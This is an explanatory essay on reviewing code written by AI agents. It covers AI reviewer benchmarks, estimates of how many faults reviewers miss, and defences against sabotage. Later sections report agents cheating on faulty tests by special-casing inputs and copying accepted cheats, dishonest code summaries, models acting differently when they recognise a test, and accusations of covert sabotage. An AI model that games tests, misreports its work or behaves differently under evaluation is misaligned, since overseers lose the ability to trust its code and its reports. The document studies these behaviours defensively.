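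A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, and agents can now write programs with proofs that a computer checks. But the proof may not cover the whole program. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) therefore focuses its tests on the compilers' unproved parts, including those that read and write text. A proof that checkout charges exactly the price it receives would also hold when checkout charges $1,999.00 for the mug, because the proof doesn't cover whether the price it receives is correct.

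For a new shop, the most useful tests are the contract examples, checks that totals follow a few rules, and end-to-end orders that cover pairs of options. Buying a mug with a real card before the shop opens and checking the bank statement is the closest equivalent to building Linux with the new `make`.

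## Reviewing the whole, and estimating what was missed

Tests reveal little about code they never run, or about a design that works now but will be hard to change. Reviewers can find such problems by reading the code. A reviewer could notice that `gift.py` adds 300 cents to a price in dollars even if no test covers buying a wrapped mug, but only by reading `gift.py` and `prices.py` together.

### What human reviewers find

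Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. Each participant had a set role and prepared alone. The group then met to find errors in the code, and the author fixed them afterward. Most teams now use a lighter process in which one or a few colleagues read a pull request when they have time and comment in writing.

Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft in 2013. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. They also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, but an AI model's are uneven and hard to predict. AI-written changes also tend to be larger and to span more files, with no sign of which parts are risky.

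According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers (models that read a change and report faults) concentrate on defects and code improvements, while people more often ask for clarification. A question such as "Is this price in cents?" can expose an interface fault, so it may be more useful than a suggestion for tidier code.

In *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood had students inspect Java code at about 100 lines an hour, which they describe as comparable to published industrial rates. At that speed, one person would need about 1,000 hours to read the 100,000-line compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in two weeks.

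People also review larger changes less effectively, and a smaller proportion of their comments are useful, according to earlier research summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Changes that mix several concerns cause similar problems. The usual advice is therefore to keep pull requests small, but a small pull request shows the reviewer less of the program.

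This matters for interface faults. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood examined the defects inspectors had found hardest to spot. Many were "delocalised", meaning the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software, as it is with the mispriced mug.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, somebody found it later and the researchers traced it back to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer received the repository and the change without being told there was a bug. It succeeded if one of its first five findings described the known bug.

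| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The last column is more relevant to hidden failures, because the bugs it covers had already got past whatever checks the project used. Opus 5 would have caught nearly two thirds of them, at an average cost of about $3 per review.

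Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They built the sample so that people had caught half of the bugs, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half. The total would be different for a project with weaker human review.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. Nine systems reviewed 174 pull requests that had introduced known defects into Python projects, and the best found about a third of the defects. The figures are probably lower mostly because the models were older. GPT-5 mini, the only model in both studies, found 33.7% of the defects when it could revise its review, almost the same as the 33.4% of post-merge bugs it found in CRBugBench.

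Neither study measures false alarms directly, because each pull request has only one labelled bug and other findings may also be correct. Pereira and colleagues instead had models judge whether each comment was useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% on this measure but found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would have thought well of it.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches (sets of edits) that agents had written for Django. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the repository and write their own tests, and each gave a verdict at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model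 does.

At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches, some without any recorded reasoning. Medium effort was almost as good as high effort for Opus, but not for the smaller models.

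These results may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. The reviewers did best where the request clearly required the tested behaviour, but that group had only six patches. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses AI review as a gate, though the paper concludes that none of the settings makes a strong gate.

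The benefit of such a gate also depends on how many changes are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong, accepting only the patches that Opus approves at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 91.2%, so nearly one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

### Faults that span several files

Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers were more likely to catch a bug if it was visible in the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds of catching such a bug were 2.6 times those for a bug that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The odds were lower for larger changes and for changes that mixed several kinds of file.

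The researchers repeated the test on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. In those repositories, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The public projects may also have been in the models' training data.

In the runs analysed, agents opened the file with the defect 95.6% of the time and reported some problem in it 80.2% of the time, but identified the actual bug only 56.2% of the time. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

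Some agents trusted comments and descriptions too readily. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition did not do what the code comment and the pull request's description said it should, but every model approved it. If a comment in the shop's checkout says "price in dollars", an AI reviewer may similarly accept it without opening the price module.

Some faults also become visible only as a change develops. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests review over several rounds, finds that existing tools do poorly on defects whose evidence is spread across discussions and successive versions of the code. This resembles the handoff problem, since a reviewer in the third round may no longer have the reason for an objection raised in the first.

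### Does a model from another developer find different faults?

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, all twenty repeat reviews by Opus gave the same verdict as before, so asking the same model again may only confirm its mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, and five errors were planted in each. A new session of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each reviewed the work. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were found by both, so together they found 85 (57%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (43%).

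The two models therefore found partly different errors, but this doesn't show that using models from different developers caused the improvement. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Where the results allowed a comparison, one review from each model found 82 of 145 errors, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. That difference could be due to chance.

Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and Claude scored highest on those by a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy. It compared Korean keywords, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.

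CRBugBench includes a similar comparison on real code. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the post-merge bugs. Three Sol reviews combined caught 53.6%, and combined reviews by Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52.8%. Pre-merge bugs followed the same pattern. Mixing models was therefore no better than running one good model three times, and both approaches cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive review did about as well (54.0%) and cost slightly less than its ordinary review.

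This evidence does not support choosing a reviewer just because another company made it. Giving reviewers different jobs may matter more, which fits Lin's impression that Cursor's specialised reviewers complemented one another. A team can also test reviewers on its own past bugs and choose two that miss different bugs.

### When acceptable changes add up to a bad design

Changes that each work on their own can still make the program worse as a whole. The software company 37signals had this problem in early 2026, when it let designers prompt agents to write features for Basecamp 5, a new version of its project-management program. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, the company's technical head, David Heinemeier Hansson, says many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually, but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers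 had to clean it up by hand.

In 37signals' July 2026 podcast *AI challenges in software development*, Heinemeier Hansson explains that an agent builds whatever a designer requests, even if it needs 700 lines where 35 would do. A human programmer might have suggested a simpler feature that gave the designer most of the benefit. The company eventually required a more senior programmer to review such changes to the main code. That programmer could keep the design and throw away all of the agent's code.

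Basecamp 5 shows that a series of defensible changes can damage a design, but it doesn't prove that reviewing changes one by one fails. There is no claim in either interview that every change had passed review, and on a couple of occasions the company merged an agent's output directly. We therefore can't tell how much of the damage a careful reviewer of each change would have prevented. Heinemeier Hansson also says that agents have improved considerably since then.

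Studies of agent-built projects have found similar problems. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten applications averaging about 17,000 lines, with a person guiding the work feature by feature. The applications scored 91% on average in manual checks of whether they worked. The researchers then used two programs that analyse code without running it. CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues, and SonarQube reported 3,193 after the researchers removed false alarms. Common problems included duplicated code and overly long or complex functions.

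Duplicated code can cause interface faults later. Suppose three agents each write their own function for rounding prices. All three may work until somebody changes the rounding rule in one of them. Then the product page and the checkout can show different totals, even though the change is correct by itself.

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) found that programs built by MetaGPT were about as likely to have structural flaws when they ran correctly as when they failed. More detailed requirements did not help. The paper describes a "Modular Mirage", in which agents put code in separate files without giving each file a coherent purpose. A reviewer who judged the design by its list of files could easily miss this. The study used older models, and the flaws increased with the amount of code, as one would expect in any program.

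Neither study shows whether people would have done better on the same projects. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closer. It had agents repeatedly extend their own programs and compared the results with the histories of 473 human-written projects. It measures "erosion", the tendency for complexity to build up in functions that are already complex. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. It also rose about five times as fast per step for agents, but a benchmark step and a step in a project's history may involve quite different amounts of work.

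Perhaps nobody chose these designs deliberately. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier work on agents making architectural decisions that no one reviews as architecture. In its own experiment, an AI reviewer that considered how well the code fitted together changed one architecture that instructions alone had not changed. Someone therefore needs to be assigned to review the whole program's design at intervals, with the power to reject a feature that already works.

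### Following one order through the shop

Another way to review the whole is to follow one user request through every part of the program that handles it. At each boundary, the reviewer notes what one side sends and what the other side expects. The table traces an order for a gift-wrapped mug through the merged code, in which agent A changed prices to dollars and agent B added a wrapping charge in cents.

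| Boundary | What crosses it | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Price module to product page | 19.99 | The page expects dollars and shows $19.99, which is correct. |
| Price module to gift wrapping | 19.99 | The wrapping code expects cents and adds 300, giving 319.99. |
| Gift wrapping to `charge` | 319.99 | `charge` expects cents and rounds the amount to 320. |
| `charge` to the payment company | 320 cents | The customer pays $3.20 for an order that should cost $22.99. |
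| Payment company to order records | "Paid" | The shop ships the mug without comparing the payment with the order total. |

Each agent's change looks correct when read on its own. The fault becomes clear in the second row, where the reviewer has to write down a unit for each side. The last row shows another weakness, which a review of changes would probably miss because no recent change introduced it.

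The reviewer should run the order and record the actual values, since names and comments can be wrong. Following an order that fails is also useful. For example, if the price database does not respond, the reviewer should check that the shop neither charges the card nor ships the mug, and that the customer sees an error.

| | Reading changes one by one | Following a request |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | Every changed line | Changed and unchanged code that the request uses |
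| Faults it suits | Mistakes inside one function or file | Mismatched units, missing steps, lost errors |
| Main gap | Effects on code outside the change | Code that the chosen requests never reach |
| When to do it | Before each merge | After related parts have been joined, and before release |

Some older evidence supports this approach, which resembles the walk-throughs that developers favoured in Perry and Stieg's survey. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) reports an experiment in which teams inspected design documents either with a checklist or from the perspective of a particular user of the document. Teams that took a user's perspective found 58% of the defects, while teams with a checklist found 43%.

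But a similar experiment with 59 students found almost no difference. In another comparison, on object-oriented code, readers with a checklist found more defects than those who followed a use case (one task that a user performs) through the program. The researchers still recommended combining the techniques because each had different strengths. None of these experiments involved agent-written code, so following requests should supplement the review of changes.

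The review can be divided differently from the coding. If one agent wrote the price module and another wrote the checkout, a third can follow a gift-wrapped order through both. It should receive the user's original request and the interface contract, but not the coding agents' explanations of why their code is correct. In a small shop, a few cases can cover most boundaries between modules, for example a gift-wrapped order, a discounted order paid with a voucher, a refund and a failed payment.

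### Estimating how many faults remain

A review produces a list of faults but does not show how many it missed. If two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their lists provides an estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

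*Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes the version for two reviewers. Let A be the number of faults the first reviewer finds, B the number the second finds and C the number that both find. If finding a fault is equally likely whether or not the other reviewer found it, the first reviewer should find the same share of the second's faults as of all N faults. So C/B = A/N, which gives:

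N = A × B / C

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in the shop, another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds, so the first reviewer's 20 faults should be about two thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain to be found.

This is only a rough estimate. Even if the reviewers are independent, a standard calculation of the sampling error gives a range from the 25 known faults to about 36. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) states that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. If the two lists have no faults in common, the formula gives no answer.

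Someone also has to check the lists before using them. False alarms inflate A and B, but two reviewers are less likely to raise the same one. If each list contained five additional false alarms, with none in common, the estimate would rise to 25 × 20 / 10 = 50. The estimate will also be too high if the checker doesn't notice that two differently worded findings describe the same fault, because that lowers C.

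### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Suppose the shop also has 20 interface faults that neither reviewer can find, because both read one module at a time. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the shop has 50 faults. The reviewers believe about five remain, when the true number is 25.

The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers can find every kind of fault. In the next example, a program has 50 easy faults, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Whether one reviewer finds a given fault doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it.

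| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by reviewer 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by reviewer 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Known after both reviews | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 faults in total. This suggests that eight remain, but 34 actually remain, and 32 of those are hard. Almost all the faults that both reviewers found are easy ones, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

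Song's experiment can test the formula because the number of planted errors is known. Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were found by both, which gives an estimate of about 102 errors in total. The true number was 150. The two reviews together missed 65 errors, while the estimate implies they missed about 17.

The estimate is worse when both reviews come from the same model. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the best pair found 64 between them. Pairing the first run with each of the others gives estimates of 71 and 77. Two sessions of one model share the training that determines what they overlook, so they aren't independent even if they never exchange messages.

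More elaborate formulas can help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that allow for differences in how hard faults are to find, how skilled reviewers are, or both. These formulas estimate missed faults from patterns in how many reviewers found each fault, so they can't account for a fault that no reviewer is able to find, however many reviewers there are. An attacker who knows how a team reviews code could choose such a fault.

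Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In Kashif and colleagues' study, CodeScene and SonarQube had only 133 design issues in common. The formula would give 1,305 × 3,193 / 133, or more than 31,000 issues in about 170,000 lines of code. This number is meaningless because the small overlap mostly reflects the different rules that the two tools check.

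For the estimate to be useful, both reviewers need the same scope but different ways of working. In the shop, both could look for interface faults, one by tracing customer orders through the system and the other by checking each module against the contract. Neither should see the other's list until both have finished. If they use similar models or methods, the team should treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

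### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Planting known faults avoids the need for a second independent reviewer. Someone adds P faults to a copy of the program without telling the reviewer where they are. If the reviewer finds p of the planted faults and R real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is R × P / p. For example, if the reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimate is 12 × 20 / 16 = 15, so about three real faults remain.

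This calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers find 80% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real faults they found are out of about 40, and about 28 remain undetected. Planting faults has a blind-spot problem too, because the person or model choosing them may leave out the kinds that are hardest to notice.

AI reviewers may do much better on planted bugs than on real ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. They scored each model by F1, which is 1 when a reviewer finds every bug and raises no false alarms, and approaches 0 when nearly all its findings are wrong or it misses nearly every bug. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

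The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers labelled the real bugs automatically, by marking any line that a fix removed or changed as buggy. Some of those edits may have been formatting or other changes unrelated to the bug, which no reviewer should report. The real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with five, so part of the difference may be due to length rather than realism. Still, many of the planted bugs were simple local mistakes, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check, and catching these would not show that a reviewer can catch the mispriced mug.

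Faults planted to test a review of interfaces should cross a boundary between modules. In the shop, someone could make one module return dollars, replace an error with a price of 0, or charge the card before the final price check. The program should still build and pass its ordinary tests with each fault in place, since reviewers will rarely have to catch faults that break the build or fail those tests. The team should delete the altered copy after the review so that nobody releases it by mistake.

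Faults from the project's own history are more realistic. The team can restore an old version that contained a fault, or put the fault back into a copy of the current program, and see whether the reviewers find it. Yang and colleagues recommend building a benchmark this way from a team's own repository. The benchmark will still lack faults that nobody has discovered.

A private history also reduces the chance that a model remembers the answer. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the descriptions of public Django issues, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines that already appeared in the descriptions. But reviews that appeared to draw on remembered fixes accepted wrong patches more often than other reviews did.

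The team should count interface faults and implementation faults separately. Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of 20 old implementation faults but only 8 of 20 old interface faults. If they also report nine new implementation faults and six new interface faults, the estimated totals for new faults are 10 implementation faults and 15 interface faults. A combined calculation would give a total of about 23 and would not show that nearly all the missed faults are interface faults.

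## Guarding against deliberate sabotage

Sabotage means putting a fault into a program on purpose. It could be harder to detect when agents divide the work, because the harm may come from two edits that each have an innocent explanation. Under the shop's contract, `get_price` returns `NoPrice` for a product without a price, never 0. Suppose the price agent makes it return 0 instead, which stops the product page from crashing. The checkout agent writes code that ships any order with a total of 0, because some orders contain only free gifts. Anyone can now order an unpriced product for free. A reviewer who reads only one of the edits may find nothing wrong with it, and nobody is assigned to read both.

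Two honest agents could make the same pair of mistakes, so we need evidence from outside the code to tell whether the mistakes were deliberate, as two cases from human projects show.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Many versions of Linux include xz Utils, a set of data compression tools. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor (code that gives an outsider hidden access) in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. According to Rapid7's *Backdoored XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024), the person who added it had worked on xz Utils for several years. The US government's alert, CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), advised users to return to an earlier version and look for signs of intrusion.

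Freund found the backdoor while looking into a delay of about half a second, according to iTnews' *Curious engineer catches backdoor in Linux compression package*. Code review had not exposed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* reports that he found it only weeks before the code would have entered the main releases of Debian and Red Hat, two of the largest versions of Linux.

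Even then, Freund could not be certain who was responsible. In the disclosure, quoted by TechTarget, Freund wrote that either the contributor was directly involved or their computer had been severely compromised. Freund thought the second less likely because the contributor had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists. Freund therefore judged intent from the contributor's messages as well as the code.

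The packages that people downloaded also differed from the public repository. Red Hat's advisory, quoted by Rapid7, states that only the download package contained all of the malicious code. Someone who reviewed every change in the repository would have seen only part of that code.

### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers for a paper on what they called "hypocrite commits". They submitted five patches from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

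The researchers revealed the deception themselves when they published the paper in February 2021. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the dispute began that April, when patches from a separate University of Minnesota project angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review its earlier ones.

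The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then re-examined 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board found none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota confirmed the board's findings, apart from one missing email address, and apologised again.

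This outcome is reassuring, but five patches are too few to measure how well the kernel's reviewers work. A reviewer can also reject a bad patch without suspecting malice.

Suspicion in this case also fell on honest work. Most of the 435 contributions were honest, and the board had said as early as 22 April that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. A notice contributed to the trouble by describing commits from the university's own addresses as submitted in "bad faith", although the deliberate ones came from the false accounts. In an exchange with Machek (2021) on the kernel mailing list, board member Kees Cook agreed that the notice should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly.

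### How often reviewers notice planted vulnerabilities

Experiments with planted vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) give better evidence about reviewers. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that let employees buy extra days of holiday. The instructions didn't mention security. One version of the code contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other failed to reject negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus five days and receive money.

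In the first review, 52 of 80 participants found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 found the missing check. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check. The remaining 60 people never found the flaw, and 45 of them were in the group with the missing check. The warning therefore helped much less when the flaw did not match a familiar attack.

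A second experiment tested whether it helps to ask for a security review from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote private data to a log file and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

| Instructions | Found the private data in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
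| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with only the seven relevant items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists had no statistically significant additional effect. Some participants had missed a flaw because they assumed somebody else would deal with it, which is easier to assume when work is divided. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Another thought a different part of the software might control the setting.

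Asking for a security review is still not enough. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

Reviewers might detect a fault divided between modules less often, because participants in both Braz experiments could see everything they needed in one short change. On the other hand, people may pay closer attention to a product they are responsible for. All three studies tested people, so they do not show whether AI reviewers would benefit as much from the same instruction.

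### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model before release. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Alignment risk is, roughly, the risk that a model does harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", citing its August 2026 Risk Report and greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

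These ratings concern catastrophes, so they are little evidence of how often a model might deliberately weaken an ordinary program. A narrower measure is whether a model reports honestly on its own code, which matters when a main agent sees only a sub-agent's summary. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

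Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to examine transcripts from behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic's card for the model barely estimates how this awareness changes its behaviour. Mythos 5.2 could therefore behave better or worse in real work than in the audits.

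The audits also differ in scale from a long project divided among agents. Anthropic scored each transcript separately. In the shop, the harm came from combining two agents' edits, and someone reading either transcript might see only a reasonable decision. The ratings give no reason to think that current models routinely sabotage their users' code, but they can't rule out rare sabotage spread over many sessions.

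In November 2026, several users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. According to *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), people took the accusation seriously because of Anthropic's own decisions. Anthropic had deliberately limited the 5.2 models' skill in some areas of AI development and announced that it had done so. But for Fable 5, it had planned restrictions on such work that users would not see, and it reversed that decision only after criticism.

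Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points to a less sinister finding in the company's own model card, that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who sees only a poor result can't tell whether the model lacked the skill, gave up early or meant to do harm. Asking the model doesn't settle this either, since Breunig notes that a model's apology is not evidence of anything.

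### When one agent's cheat becomes another's example

An agent that cheats on a test is usually trying to get its work accepted, not to cause harm. But like sabotage, the cheating leaves a deliberate fault in code that passes its checks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint, examines how such cheating spreads. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

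Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

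| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

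The contrast between 94% and 4% may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because it compares teams where cheating had already arisen with teams where it had not, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Vaid made a cleaner comparison by planting the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time.

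Starting a new session removed most of the effect. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Losing context in a handoff can therefore be useful, although the first agent's faulty code would remain in a real repository.

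Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had one faulty test, so these rates do not measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary projects. Instructions alone also failed to prevent cheating in a Google DeepMind experiment. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, stopping the agents from communicating would not have prevented the cheating and would have kept them from checking one another.

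*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in a single repository, where earlier code takes the place of the shared record. Mawer built a small checkout library that adds 15% tax and gave it three tests that no single tax rate could satisfy. An agent could pass them all only by writing a special case for one input or by changing the tests. Some copies of the repository already contained a special case that returned 0.09 for a price of 0.07, instead of the correct 0.08. According to a comment next to it, the special case had been approved in a pull request.

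None of the 200 runs, which used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, copied the trick. Mawer attributes the difference from the Harvard results to what each system accepts. The choice of model may also explain much of it, because Vaid's only Anthropic model never cheated either. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 1.5%.

In 80 of the runs, the agents were working on code that contained the old special case, and none of them removed it. Their job was to fix a failing test, so leaving unrelated code alone was defensible. But every agent in a divided project has its own job, so a one-cent overcharge can remain through many sessions in which each agent behaves reasonably.

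### Defences that do not depend on guessing intent

Accidents and sabotage can produce the same code, so the most useful rules apply to every change, regardless of who made it or why. None of these studies tested the rules below on large projects divided among agents, so the evidence for them comes mostly from the cases above.

**Recorded authorship** helps a team find related changes after a harmful one is discovered, although it doesn't stop the harmful change itself. The Minnesota board could list 435 contributions to check because it knew who had sent them. Such records are less reliable when contributors use false accounts. For agents, a developer's name on a commit doesn't identify the session that made the change, since one developer may run dozens of sessions. The harness, rather than the agent, should record the model, session, assignment and approver for each change, because an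 agent could leave something out.

**Separate approval** means that no agent can accept its own work. This would not have prevented the unpriced product if different reviewers had approved the price module and the checkout, so any change to what crosses an interface also needs the approval of the interface's owner. Approving code too easily can do harm. In Vaid's experiments, automatic acceptance made a cheat look permitted, and the paper suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Mawer's special case shows that a team also needs a way to withdraw an approval and delete the code.

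**Reproducible builds** let anyone check that a released program came from the published code. A build is reproducible if the same source always produces identical files, so two people can build it on separate machines and compare the results. With xz Utils, the relevant comparison was between the source package that people downloaded and the public repository. It would have revealed a difference, but somebody would still have had to investigate, since release packages can differ for innocent reasons. A reproducible build offers no protection against a fault in the published code, such as the one that produced the $1,999.00 mug.

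**Limited permissions** reduce the damage any one agent can do. The price agent needs to edit the price module and run tests, but it doesn't need to change the contract tests, publish a release or use the shop's live payment account. Limiting permissions is a sound first step because it works equally well against a confused agent, a malicious one and one steered by an attacker. But it can't stop an agent from writing a fault into its own module, such as returning 0 for a missing price.

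**Whole-system review** is the only one of the five that checks directly for harmful combinations. A reviewer who follows an order for a product with no price from the product page to the warehouse would see that the shop ships it for free. Given the results of the second Braz experiment, the reviewer should have explicit instructions to look for security problems.

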